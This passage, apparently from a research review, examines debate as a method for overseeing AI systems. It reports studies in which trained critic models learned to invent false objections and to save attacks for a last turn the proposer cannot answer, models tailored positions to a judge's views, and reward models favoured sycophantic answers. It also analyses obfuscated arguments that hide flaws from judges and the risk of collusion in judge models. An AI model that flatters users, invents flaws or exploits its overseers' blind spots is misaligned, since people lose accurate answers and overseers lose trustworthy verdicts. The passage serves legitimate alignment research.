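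The compost example is the most favourable case for debate because Bob multiplies the bed's length, width and depth, and the gardener can check the result with a tape measure. Without a critic, Alice scored 0.20 higher by agreeing with the gardener than by correcting him, but with Bob as critic she scores 0.45 lower by agreeing.

A correction can be much more likely to score above a sycophantic answer if it explains the user's error. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Alice could explain the error without an opponent, but Bob gives her a stronger reason to.

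In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people's existing beliefs more directly. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific factual claims. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% to 60.0%). The sceptics improved by seven points after debates and five after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

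Some of the consultancies resembled sycophancy, because the consultant happened to support the judge's mistaken first answer. Judges corrected themselves in only 19% of these sessions. When the consultant instead argued for the truth, 75% of mistaken judges switched to the correct answer. In debates, the figure was 62% for mistaken judges with low confidence, 50% for those with moderate confidence and 33% for those who felt sure. Debate therefore seems much better at correcting mistaken judges than a sycophantic adviser alone, but worse than an honest one. This fits the earlier finding that judges endorse fewer wrong answers when they hear from a critic.

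When the gardener believes the moon affects planting, the contest can make sycophancy worse. Suppose Alice recommends sowing on Saturday because the moon will be waxing. Bob could cite the trials, but the gardener dismisses them, so this would raise Bob's expected reward only from 0.10 to 0.12. Warning that the moon will be in Leo, which moon gardeners consider a barren sign, would raise it to 0.30. If Alice says the moon doesn't matter, Bob can accuse her of ignoring generations of gardeners, which raises his expected reward from 0.60 to 0.85.

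Bob does better by appealing to the gardener's belief whatever Alice says, so he has no reason to tell the truth even though his reward is fully opposed to hers. Alice does better by agreeing with the belief, and her advantage from agreeing grows from 0.50 without a critic to 0.55 with one. The gardener then hears two apparent experts argue about which phase and sign are best, while neither questions whether the moon matters.

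Models adapt to a judge's views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded four models' positions on 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. They then described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it, and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. The two OpenAI models switched to the judge's side more often when they expected an opponent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so more often when they expected none. The models had not been trained by debate, which would reinforce switching if it wins verdicts.

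The models were more persuasive when they defended their own positions. But the judge, a smaller Claude model told to be objective, chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, regardless of who was debating. Either one side was usually easier to defend, or the judge's own views mattered more than the arguments.

A debate can also strengthen a judge's false belief when neither debater knows about it. Carro and colleagues (2026) instructed AI judges to hold a false general belief about a topic, without telling the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under this instruction fell from 13% to 8% after debates but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancies, probably because half of the consultants argued for the truth unopposed, while every debate included new arguments for the false belief. GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell after debates, from 17% to 6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose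 from 4% to 20%, and two other commercial models improved too. These judges may have been following an instruction rather than holding a belief, so they are an imperfect substitute for stubborn people.

### The missing experiment

There is almost no direct evidence about sycophancy after debate training. The studies of COVID-19 claims and of judges with false beliefs measured how debate changed verdicts, but did not train the debaters. Kenton and colleagues did train debaters, but only on maths, and they leave sycophancy to future work. They warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sycophantic arguments from sound ones when the question is subjective. In 2018, Irving and colleagues asked whether debate would still produce good behaviour on moral questions when the judge is biased, which is still unknown.

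An experiment could use questions with known answers and add a user's opinion to each prompt, correct in half the prompts and wrong in the rest. Researchers would train one copy of a policy with a lone judge and another with debate, using the same learning rate and number of updates to Alice's answers. The judges would share the users' opinions. Some would change their minds when shown a clear disproof, and others would not. For judges, researchers could fine-tune AI models to behave this way or screen people for strong beliefs, as Rahman and colleagues did.

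After training, they would test Alice without a critic, as in deployment. They would ask each question with and without the user's opinion and measure how much a wrong opinion lowered her accuracy. They would also include correct opinions, because otherwise a model that contradicted every user would not appear sycophantic. Separate ratings could track empty praise, which might increase without affecting accuracy.

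The researchers should also count how often Bob appeals to the judge's belief, and repeat the training with that belief hidden from both players. If the argument about the gardener is right, debate will reduce sycophancy when the judge is persuadable. When the judge is stubborn, debate will have little effect on sycophancy or even increase it, especially if the players know what the judge believes.

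In another test, a user could ask Alice "Are you sure?" after she answers. In debates with a rebuttal, she gets more reward when she successfully defends her solution, so training might make her less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. It might also make her less likely to admit a mistake.

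## Failures that the contest creates

Debate adds a player who is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer, even if the answer is right. A lone judge also makes mistakes, but no one is rewarded for getting it to reject good work.

In the example of the shop with falling sales, the judge heard Bob's best fair objections and gave the correct payment-page explanation a score of 0.6 and the wrong discount explanation 0.3. Bob's reward is one minus the score, so he gets 0.4 for objecting fairly to the correct answer and 0.7 for exposing the wrong one. Suppose he instead invents payment company records that show no fault in March. The judge cannot check them, and the correct answer's score falls to 0.2. Bob's reward doubles to 0.8, which is more than he gets for exposing the wrong answer. The wrong answer now scores higher, 0.3 to 0.2, so training moves Alice towards blaming the discount.

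A false objection that hurts both answers may do less harm. If Bob complains that neither explanation rules out every other cause, the score for the discount might fall to 0.1 and the score for the payment page to 0.2, but the payment page, which is the right answer, is still ahead. The damage to Alice's training depends on whether Bob's false objections hurt right answers more than wrong ones.

### Critics that condemn correct solutions

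In a 2026 research update on debate training, Wells, Velja and colleagues reported that critics learned to make false objections. They used the harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics problems. The model Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge.

One experiment compared two debates with two single-player runs, consultancy and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The shorter debate had a solution, a critique and a verdict. The longer one added a rebuttal from the proposer and a closing statement from the critic.

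Alice's accuracy on new problems rose in all four runs. Both debate runs did better than consultancy and worse than RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, its verdicts were almost perfect at the start, and the four runs ended close together.

In the longer debate, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped steeply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge drifted in the same direction, but more slowly and less far.

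The transcripts show why. Bob had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotive language, such as complaining that it fell short of a complete proof. In the longer debate, he would first agree that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in his closing statement, when Alice could no longer reply. The judge could see the contradiction but still sided with him.

Some of these rejections may come from an unclear standard. The researchers graded solutions only by their answers, but a solution can reach the right answer without being a complete proof. They were also unsure whether the verdicts they offered the judge suited the task. The gain in Alice's accuracy is tentative too, because each curve comes from a single run and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

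By contrast, the untrained critics of Elasky and colleagues, which were free to agree, hardly changed how often judges rejected right answers.

### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

Alice could still learn from a judge that was increasingly wrong because training compares her answers with one another. If the judge becomes harsher towards all of them, the average reward falls, and subtracting that average from each reward removes most of the effect.

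Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 60 are right. The table shows four ways the judge might treat them.

| Bob's critiques | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct verdicts | Effect on Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 78% | Improves |
| Harsh | 30% | 5% | 0.25 | 56% | Improves more slowly |
| Overwhelming | 3% | 3% | 0 | 41% | Learns nothing |
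| Harsher on right answers | 5% | 15% | −0.10 | 37% | Gets worse |

When critiques are harsh, the judge rejects 70% of right answers, and Alice's average reward falls from 0.70 to 0.20. But a right answer gets an average reward of 0.30, compared with 0.05 for a wrong one. Subtracting Alice's average reward gives right answers an advantage of +0.10 and wrong answers an advantage of −0.15, so training still favours right answers.

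Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this result for training with GRPO. Let $J$ be the acceptance rate of right answers minus that of wrong ones, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer. In their simplest model, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. As long as $J$ stays above zero, the judge's errors change only how long learning takes. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$, as the model predicts.

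The share of correct verdicts can therefore be misleading. Suppose only 10 of 100 answers are right, and the judge rejects all 10 but accepts 5% of the wrong ones. More than 85% of its verdicts are correct, but training on them makes Alice worse.

Learning can also stall before $J$ reaches zero. If the judge accepts 3% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, and votes once on each, about 84% of groups of eight answers contain no accepted answer. All eight answers in such a group get the same reward, so Alice learns nothing from them. DeepMind's runs with unlimited critiques carried this risk because Bob won almost every debate.

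Experiments with imperfect checkers suggest that training can tolerate many errors if they are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers. Reversing 30% of the groups lowered performance by about two points on average, although the uncertainty was wide, and the drop was substantial from 40% upward. If the chance of a reversal is $q$, the average training signal is multiplied by $1-2q$, so it weakens but keeps its direction until $q$ reaches one half.

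Bob looks for objections that work on this particular judge, so his errors are not random. In the same study, a language model sometimes replaced the tests. The policy's best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model as checker, and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter one. The two checkers differed both in how often they erred and in what kind of errors they made, so the study cannot separate these causes.

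An average can also hide failures on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training with program tests that were too lenient but still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones overall. As the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts, incorrect programs did not become more common. But in one run, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance. Bob's false critiques might likewise leave $J$ positive overall but make it negative on the hardest questions, where his claims are most difficult to check.

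### Why DeepMind saw less of this

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind trained debaters on maths at about the same time, and their judge stayed reliable for much longer. They think this was mainly because their task was harder. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's harder problems gave both Alice and Bob real skills to learn. DeepMind also used more capable models and updated all of their parameters.

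This explanation is plausible. If Alice is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 solutions that Bob practises on reach the right answer, so he can win those debates only with unfounded objections.

But the experiments differed in other ways that could matter as much. DeepMind limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and told the judge to consider only the final answer, which makes it harder for Bob to win by calling a correct solution incomplete. Alice spoke last in DeepMind's three-turn debates, whereas Bob spoke last in both formats that Wells and colleagues used. Bob also bluffed in DeepMind's experiments when DeepMind weakened the judge.

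DeepMind's runs with the weakened judge also fit the theory about $J$. When this judge saw a rebuttal, it started out less reliable than the normal judge without one, but its verdicts deteriorated at about the same rate, and Alice ended up nearly as accurate as she did with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how reliable it is at first.

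### The advantage of speaking last

Whoever speaks last can adapt to everything said before and cannot be contradicted. Kovařík and Carey show that this helps even between perfect players who never lie. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ be the judge's final estimate after one player says $x$ to raise it and the other says $y$ to lower it. Then

$$\max_x \min_y \varphi(x,y) \;\le\; \min_y \max_x \varphi(x,y)$$

The left side is the estimate when the player who wants a high estimate speaks first. The right side is the estimate when that player speaks second, which is never worse for that player than speaking first.

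Experimental results differ on how much speaking order matters. Carro and colleagues ran debates on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument. In all but one pairing of models, the AI judge favoured the second speaker far more often than chance would explain. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* reports no significant difference between taking turns and speaking simultaneously, but those debaters had not been trained to exploit the last turn. People who judged detective stories for Liu and colleagues tended to favour the first speaker, but each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the stories themselves may explain the preference.

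One remedy is to choose the speaking order at random, as Kovařík and Carey do in their model. This treats the players equally over many debates, but one player still speaks last in each debate. A random order also doesn't suit the proposer-critic form, because Bob needs a solution before he can criticise it.

Wells and colleagues propose simultaneous closing statements but had not yet tested them. Bob could no longer wait for Alice's closing statement before choosing his own, but he could still save a false objection for the end, when she would have no turn left to answer it. A ban on new arguments in closing statements would help if someone enforced it. Liu and colleagues applied such a rule to evidence, letting debaters reinterpret facts in the last round but not introduce new ones.

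Giving Alice the final turn moves the advantage to her, which helped DeepMind's weakened judge. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, however, adding a rebuttal to debates about Lean proofs raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy, as one would expect if the proposer used the last word to defend wrong proofs.

### When one role overpowers the other

A contest teaches Alice little if Bob always wins or always loses. The usual protection against a dominant critic is a word limit. The original proposal by Irving and colleagues called for short statements up to a limit, and experience with AI judges has added a more specific reason for one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that because the judge preferred longer arguments, the researchers had trouble telling whether a new prompt had improved the debate or only made the arguments longer.

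Bob won almost every debate until DeepMind set word limits, but the right limit has to be found by trial and error. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy held steady.

A critic that is too weak causes a different problem. In RLAC, the critic earns a reward only if an outside check confirms its objection. Wu and colleagues found that in their biography experiments, the critic at first raised minor or mistaken points, and the share of correct facts dipped from 65.3% to 64.1% before it began to climb. In their programming experiments, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% in three rounds, as the writer learned what the critic looked for. With a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39%.

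### Strategies that chase each other

The players may also keep changing without improving. Suppose Alice can write terse or detailed proofs, and Bob can complain about missing steps or claim that the detail hides an error. The complaint beats 60% of terse proofs and 20% of detailed ones, while the claim beats 20% of terse proofs and 60% of detailed ones.

If Alice writes tersely, Bob learns to complain about missing steps. When she adds detail, he switches to complaining about hidden errors, and she becomes terse again. Each change raises one player's reward for a while, but the mathematics never improves. At the equilibrium, each player uses each of their two options half the time, and Bob wins 40% of the time.

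DeepMind tested for cycling by matching players from one stage of training against opponents from slightly earlier or later stages. This test would probably have revealed a fast cycle, because each new Alice would have kept beating the previous Bob throughout training. The researchers instead saw consistent gains only in the early part. The test might miss a slow cycle, because the stages were only 5% of training apart and the changes between them could be too small to notice.

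The researchers had also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, which slows training. Another option is to train each player against a mixture of past opponents, as some versions of Nash learning do. In the example, Alice would face both of Bob's complaints and have less reason to switch back and forth between the two styles.

### Practice in persuasion

Both players train to win over a judge, so they may become more persuasive in ways unrelated to the truth. Some evidence suggests that this training can be harmless. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points to the debaters trained by Arnesen and colleagues, which made the judge more accurate as they became stronger. But those debaters could win by finding better quotations from a story the judge couldn't see, while a critic of a correct maths solution has no comparable evidence to find.

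Such a critic has to argue against what it believes, and language models can do this well. When Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare a model's arguments for and against its own position, GPT-5 rated the arguments against it as clearer, more relevant, better supported and more attacking. But in the debates, models won more often when they defended what they believed, so better presentation did not fully make up for the weaker case.

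Word limits solve only part of this problem. Liu and colleagues tested four manipulative techniques on human judges. Extra length moved verdicts by an estimated 11.1 percentage points, an early anchoring claim by 9.2, jargon by 7.2 and logical fallacies by 7.1. None of the four estimates was statistically significant alone, and the researchers kept only debates in which the technique had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. If the estimates are roughly right, a word limit still leaves three effective techniques that fit into a short critique.

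Developers could train the judge to resist such techniques. In autumn 2023, Anthropic described a form of debate in which the judge trains extensively on questions with known answers. But the judge learns from a fixed set of debaters, so it may be unprepared for tricks that new debaters discover.

### Making false objections costly

A more direct remedy is to penalize Bob for objections that turn out to be false. Sometimes the judge does this without being told to. Arcadia Alignment's critics had no private space for reasoning, so they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. By then, the judge was suspicious of the real one too. A trained critic can avoid raising this suspicion by never withdrawing an objection.

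Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty whenever Alice can show that a critique is unfounded. Suppose a false objection adds $g_F$ to Bob's expected reward and a true one adds $g_T$. A check catches false objections with probability $d$ and wrongly condemns true ones with probability $e$. A penalty $k$ deters the false objections without silencing the true ones only if

$$\frac{g_F}{d} < k < \frac{g_T}{e}$$

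In the shop example, the invented records add 0.4 to Bob's reward, and the true objection to the discount adds 0.5. If a check catches half of the false objections and wrongly flags a tenth of the true ones, any penalty between 0.8 and 5 deters false objections without deterring true ones. But suppose the check is the same judge ruling on Alice's complaints, and it upholds 30% of her complaints about false objections and 40% of those about true ones. The penalty would then have to be both above 1.33 and below 1.25, which is impossible.

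The penalty's effect also depends on who receives the deducted points. If Alice gets them, the game remains constant-sum, but she gains by complaining about every critique. If nobody does, the total score varies, and both players may prefer to stay silent rather than risk an exchange.

An outside check doesn't rely on the judge that Bob has learned to mislead. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their model because, they argue, lying doesn't benefit a debater if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and punish it. The judge in their model can check only one fact per debate.

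The check can be imperfect. The programming data that Wu and colleagues used contained faulty tests, and a reward model trained on such data lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's score on one benchmark from 91.5 to 89.0, while RLAC raised it to 93.3. But the check must provide some information, because random results removed the benefit in the biography experiments.

A critic's reward has to depend on whether its objection is sound, as well as on its verdict. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critic which only has to say whether an answer is right will be correct half the time by guessing. Rewarding the verdict alone therefore rewards many critiques with faulty reasoning.

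*ReCrit* (2026) proposes a reward based on how a round of criticism changes a solution. Turning a wrong solution into a right one scores 1, turning a right one into a wrong one scores −1, keeping a right one scores 0.6, and leaving a wrong one wrong scores −0.1. This removes the incentive to attack good work, but it requires the correct answers, which developers lack on the tasks where they most want to use debate.

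### The price of a second player

Debate also costs more to run. In the longer format used by Wells and colleagues, the models write six passages per problem, including private reasoning, whereas a proposer alone would write two. Each debate generated about 4,500 tokens. A training step with 512 debates cost around $2.50, and a run of 100 steps around $250. Even with small models and short texts, the researchers note, testing four set-ups three times each could cost $3,000.

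DeepMind's debates also needed more training steps to reach peak accuracy, partly because half of each batch went to training Bob. Alice and Bob shared one set of parameters, so learning one role may have interfered with the other. Separate models would avoid this interference but need twice the memory.

### If only the proposer is deployed

Developers who deploy only Alice's first answer may not care whether Bob was honest. Wells and colleagues consider this defensible, since Alice improved despite Bob's false critiques. It remains defensible as long as right answers keep receiving more reward than wrong ones on the questions that matter.

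Even then, false critiques influence which right answers Alice learns to give. Suppose she can solve a problem with a short proof that survives Bob's attacks 10% of the time or a laborious one that survives 30%. Training moves her towards the laborious proof, although both are correct. On open-ended questions, the same pressure could favour cautious answers over bolder ones that are right but harder to defend, and accuracy on maths problems would not reveal this.

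The deployed model may also have played Bob, the critic, during training. When one set of parameters plays both roles, the model that answers users has practised inventing flaws and sounding certain about them. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on persuasion and deception to future work. The risk of invented flaws is more obvious if developers also want to use the critic, for example to help people review code, because a reviewer who receives a confident objection to every program will soon ignore all the objections.

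False critiques also make training harder to supervise. Alice's reward can fall while she improves, as in the table above, so a developer without an answer key cannot use the reward to tell whether training is working. Mixing in some questions with known answers would let the developer estimate $J$ during training and stop if it approached zero. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that those questions resemble the rest, and Bob may find it much easier to mislead a judge about a research plan than about algebra.

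## Failures that an opponent leaves in place

Training with an opponent can fail in the same way as training with a lone judge. Some errors survive a debate because neither player can find them, and penalizing false objections does not help a critic that cannot find a valid one. Other errors survive because the judge would choose the wrong answer even after hearing the best case against it.

### An error that nobody can locate

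In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that, in experiments with human debaters, a player could defend a false conclusion with a long argument and win because the opponent could not say where the argument went wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* defines an obfuscated argument as one that both players know contains a flaw, but in which finding the flaw would take either of them an infeasible amount of computation.

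Suppose Alice claims that a new bridge will stand for a century, and supports the claim with a calculation of 1,000 steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and one is wrong. Bob has seen similar bridges fail, so he is sure that the conclusion is false. But every step looks sound, and checking one properly takes days. The debate ends with the judge checking a single step of Bob's choice. Bob has to guess, so he picks the faulty step in about one debate out of 1,000, and Alice wins the rest.

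Bob could instead tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but he could say the same about a correct calculation of the same length, and the judge cannot tell the two apart. If the judge accepts the objection, no long argument can win, even a sound one. If the judge rejects it, Alice can keep winning with long arguments for false conclusions.

Bob adds nothing here, because without him a judge who checks one random step would catch the error just as rarely. Alice does not need to know where the error is either. If long arguments for false conclusions earn reward, she can learn to write them without planning to hide anything.

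Bob can be certain that Alice has made an error and still be unable to find it. For example, let $N$ be the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. A fast test can prove that $N$ is not prime without revealing its divisors. Alice claims that $N$ is prime, which means that no number from 2 to $\sqrt{N}$ divides it. She splits this range in half and says that neither half contains a divisor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to know which, he would have to find out which half contains the smaller prime. That is far beyond any practical method for numbers of this size. After about 1,000 halvings, the players reach a single number, which almost certainly does not divide $N$. The judge checks it and rules for Alice.

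In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob won because he knew which half Alice had miscounted. Here he could still win by showing the judge the fast test. He has nothing like that test to show when he knows from experience that a conclusion is wrong but can't turn that experience into an argument.

Researchers have little evidence about how often trained models would produce such arguments. In an online discussion, Irving said that most experiments since 2020 had lacked the power to detect the problem, and that he hoped for datasets designed to provoke it. The DeepMind runs do not show how often it occurs, because a solution to a competition problem is short enough for Bob to check line by line.

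### Estimating every step instead of finding the bad one

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol, developed with Georgios Piliouras, in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium even when the two players have similar computing power.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the steps as follows:

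1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into smaller claims that are meant to establish it.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks each smaller claim is.
3. Alice chooses the smaller claim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth.
4. The players repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that is simple enough to check.
5. A judge decides whether this last claim is true, and the verdict determines the rewards. Alice gains by exposing bad estimates, and Bob gains by making good ones.

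Alice's choice is like a bet against Bob's estimate. Suppose Bob gives each of the 1,000 steps in the bridge calculation a probability of 99.9%. At fair odds, a bet that a particular step is true would win Alice 0.001 if she is right and cost her 0.999 if she is wrong. If she doesn't know which step is faulty, her average gain is

$$0.999 \times 0.001 - 0.001 \times 0.999 = 0$$

Bob has not found the error, but Alice cannot use his ignorance to her advantage. His estimates also leave her conclusion in doubt. He gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right, so if errors in different steps were independent, the chance that all the steps are right would be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Alice has therefore failed to establish her claim, although nobody can identify where it goes wrong.

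This solution has a drawback when all 1,000 steps are correct and Alice knows it. Bob cannot distinguish this calculation from the flawed one, so he again gives each step a 99.9% chance of being correct. Alice wins every bet, but each win is worth only 0.001, which gives Bob little reason to improve. An estimate of 99.999% per step would have raised the chance for the whole calculation from 37% to 99%, so the verdict depends on differences that barely affect the reward.

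The proof therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the verdict on the main one. Like the protocol designed by Li and colleagues, this one cannot handle arguments in which every step is essential, such as the bridge calculation. According to the safety case sketch, the protocol gives no answer to unstable questions. This avoids false answers, but the protocol will be of little use if most research questions turn out to be unstable.

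Alice must also be able to get the smaller claims right and argue for them in steps that the judge can check. Irving stresses this condition because mathematicians can rewrite a fragile problem so that many separate pieces of evidence support its answer. The rewritten problem would look stable, but that doesn't help if Alice cannot work out the evidence. Much expert knowledge may not meet this condition either. A doctor who has seen many cases may recognise a rare illness at once without being able to derive the diagnosis from simpler facts.

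Finally, the guarantee applies to players near equilibrium, so training has to get them there.

### A first attempt to train the two players

Guan and Hou tried to do this with small language models on QuALITY, a collection of questions about long stories. They started Alice and Bob as identical copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained them separately. Alice broke up a claim such as "this is the correct answer to the question", and more capable commercial models judged the final claims by majority vote.

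Bob's training minimised the Brier score, which is the squared difference between his probability $p$ and the truth $y$, where $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$(y-p)^2$$

Guan and Hou updated Bob in every training round. They updated Alice with GRPO in every fifth round, rewarding it for choosing claims that Bob had misjudged and for breaking up the main claim in ways that led to correct answers.

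Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed near 60%, and his Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her answers stayed close to the starting model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, so a verdict on one was little evidence about the other. Bob's estimates stayed close to 50%. His penalty for an estimate of exactly 50% is 0.25 whether the claim is true or false, so that estimate is safe, but it gives the judge no information.

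Guan and Hou say the players converged to degenerate strategies, and they blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. Their measurements fit the simpler description that learning had hardly begun. The smallest Alice trained for at most 100 rounds and received no more than about 20 updates. The eight-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment did not test the protocol on the problem it is meant to solve.

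The result is still a useful warning that this kind of training is difficult in practice. DeepMind's debaters did learn, but they were far more capable models playing a simpler game. Prover-estimator debate also requires Alice to divide claims sensibly and Bob to give meaningful probabilities for free-form statements. Guan and Hou recommend establishing each ability separately, then training the players against each other, and only then testing for hidden flaws.

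### A judge who is wrong after hearing everything

Even if both players are perfect and can find every flaw, debate trains Alice to give the answer that the judge rates highest after the best critique. If the judge still prefers a wrong answer, Alice learns to give it. Single-model supervision also trains a model to give that wrong answer whenever a judge working without an opponent's critique prefers it.

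The safety case sketch describes the best that debate could achieve in terms of a hypothetical process that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has people judge each branch. Nobody could run this process in practice, but a good debate protocol is supposed to reach the same conclusions by following only one branch. If people would be wrong after the full process, a perfect protocol would reach the same wrong conclusion.

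In an oversight game, a judge's random errors matter less than predictable ones, such as those caused by a cognitive bias. Suppose a debate can end at any of 100 simple claims, and the judge is wrong about five of them. A test on randomly chosen claims would show the judge to be 95% accurate, but if a player can lead every debate to one of those five, the judge may get nearly every verdict wrong.

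A judge can also be right about each claim it sees and still support a false conclusion. Suppose Alice argues that doctors may give a certain drug to anyone. In one branch, she claims that the drug is "safe", meaning that no patient died in the trial, which is true. In another, she claims that doctors may give a safe drug to anyone, which is reasonable if "safe" means harmless in general. Her conclusion depends on "safe" changing meaning between branches, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch cannot notice the change. Some protocols let the opponent cross-examine Alice and punish such inconsistencies. The sketch acknowledges that prover-estimator debate does not, and proposes combining the two approaches in future work.

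In large-scale training, a model would usually imitate the human judge, which adds another source of error. Developers would need to know how often people are wrong and how accurately the model predicts their judgements. They can test both on mathematics, where the right answers are available, but success there may not carry over to research strategy. The model might also misrepresent people's judgements deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the players. The sketch argues that this model need not be superhuman, so developers might be able to show that it is incapable of this.

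Irving and the other contributors to the sketch suggested in 2025 that debaters could block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. In the example with 100 claims, an honest player would block the five that the judge gets wrong, and the debate would have to end at one of the other 95. This would work without improving the judge, as long as the judge was reliable on enough of the remaining claims to settle the question.

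It is difficult to decide when a player may block an opponent's claim. For example, Alice blames a competitor's discount for a shop's fall in online sales in March, and Bob points out that the discount began in April. If Alice can block this objection by asserting that people often misread advertisements, the judge never hears the fact that refutes her. The developers could limit each player to ten blocks, but an honest case would then have to survive the loss of any ten claims, and a case that rests on one decisive date would not.

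The players would also have to know where people go wrong. Models that learned from human writing may share some human biases, in which case neither player would think to block the affected claims. If the developers asked the judge whether a block was justified, they would be relying on the judgement the block was meant to avoid.

### Questions of value and taste

No fact settles some questions, so the judge cannot be wrong about them in the ordinary sense. Suppose a city asks Alice whether to build a park or housing on its one empty site. Debate can correct a false estimate of the cost or the number of new homes, but people who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much a park is worth.

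Suppose 55% of well-informed judges prefer housing and 45% prefer the park, so Alice's average reward is 0.55 for recommending housing and 0.45 for the park. As with the raters' mild preference for agreement, training can turn this small difference into a strong habit. If Alice begins by giving each answer half the time and the drift penalty is weak ($\beta = 0.02$), the ideal policy recommends housing more than 99% of the time. Bob's objections may make the judges think harder, but they reveal no error in either answer. If his best objection lowers each answer's reward by 0.2, the difference is still 0.1, and Alice learns the same policy.

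Developers could instead ask Alice what share of people would prefer housing after hearing both sides. This question has a checkable answer, like the prediction about how many people would find a caffeine study flawed, so debate could train Alice to report opinion accurately. But someone still has to decide whether to follow the majority and whose opinions count. The safety case sketch avoids these problems because its argument covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes value judgements.

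### When the players outgrow the judge

An opponent that trains with Alice can keep up with her, but the judge usually stays the same. Opponents may also protect less well than their growing ability suggests. Elasky and colleagues cite a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models become better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the ability gap widens between an overseer and the system it oversees. They rated both using Elo, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent expects to score about one point in eleven games. They studied four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a wargame.

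In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Adding levels narrows the capability gap between each model and its overseer, but gives the chain more points at which it can fail. For example, if each level works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten levels works $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time.

At a total gap of 400 points, debate had an estimated success rate of about 52%, and the other three games had rates between 9% and 14%. Elasky and colleagues note that success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

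Debate's lead over the other games is encouraging, but debate still failed almost half the time, so it would be a poor safeguard by itself. None of the other games used a lone judge to score an answer, so the comparison cannot show whether an opponent slows the decline relative to single-model supervision. The experiment also used existing models that had not been trained against these overseers, and such training could make the overseen system better at exploiting them.

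In theory, debate can work even when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, because perfect debaters can reduce a problem in PSPACE to a question the judge can answer. In practice, that final question may still be too hard. Someone who cannot follow a new theory of physics may also be unable to follow the decisive objection to it, even if the critic explains it honestly.

### From good rewards to good behaviour

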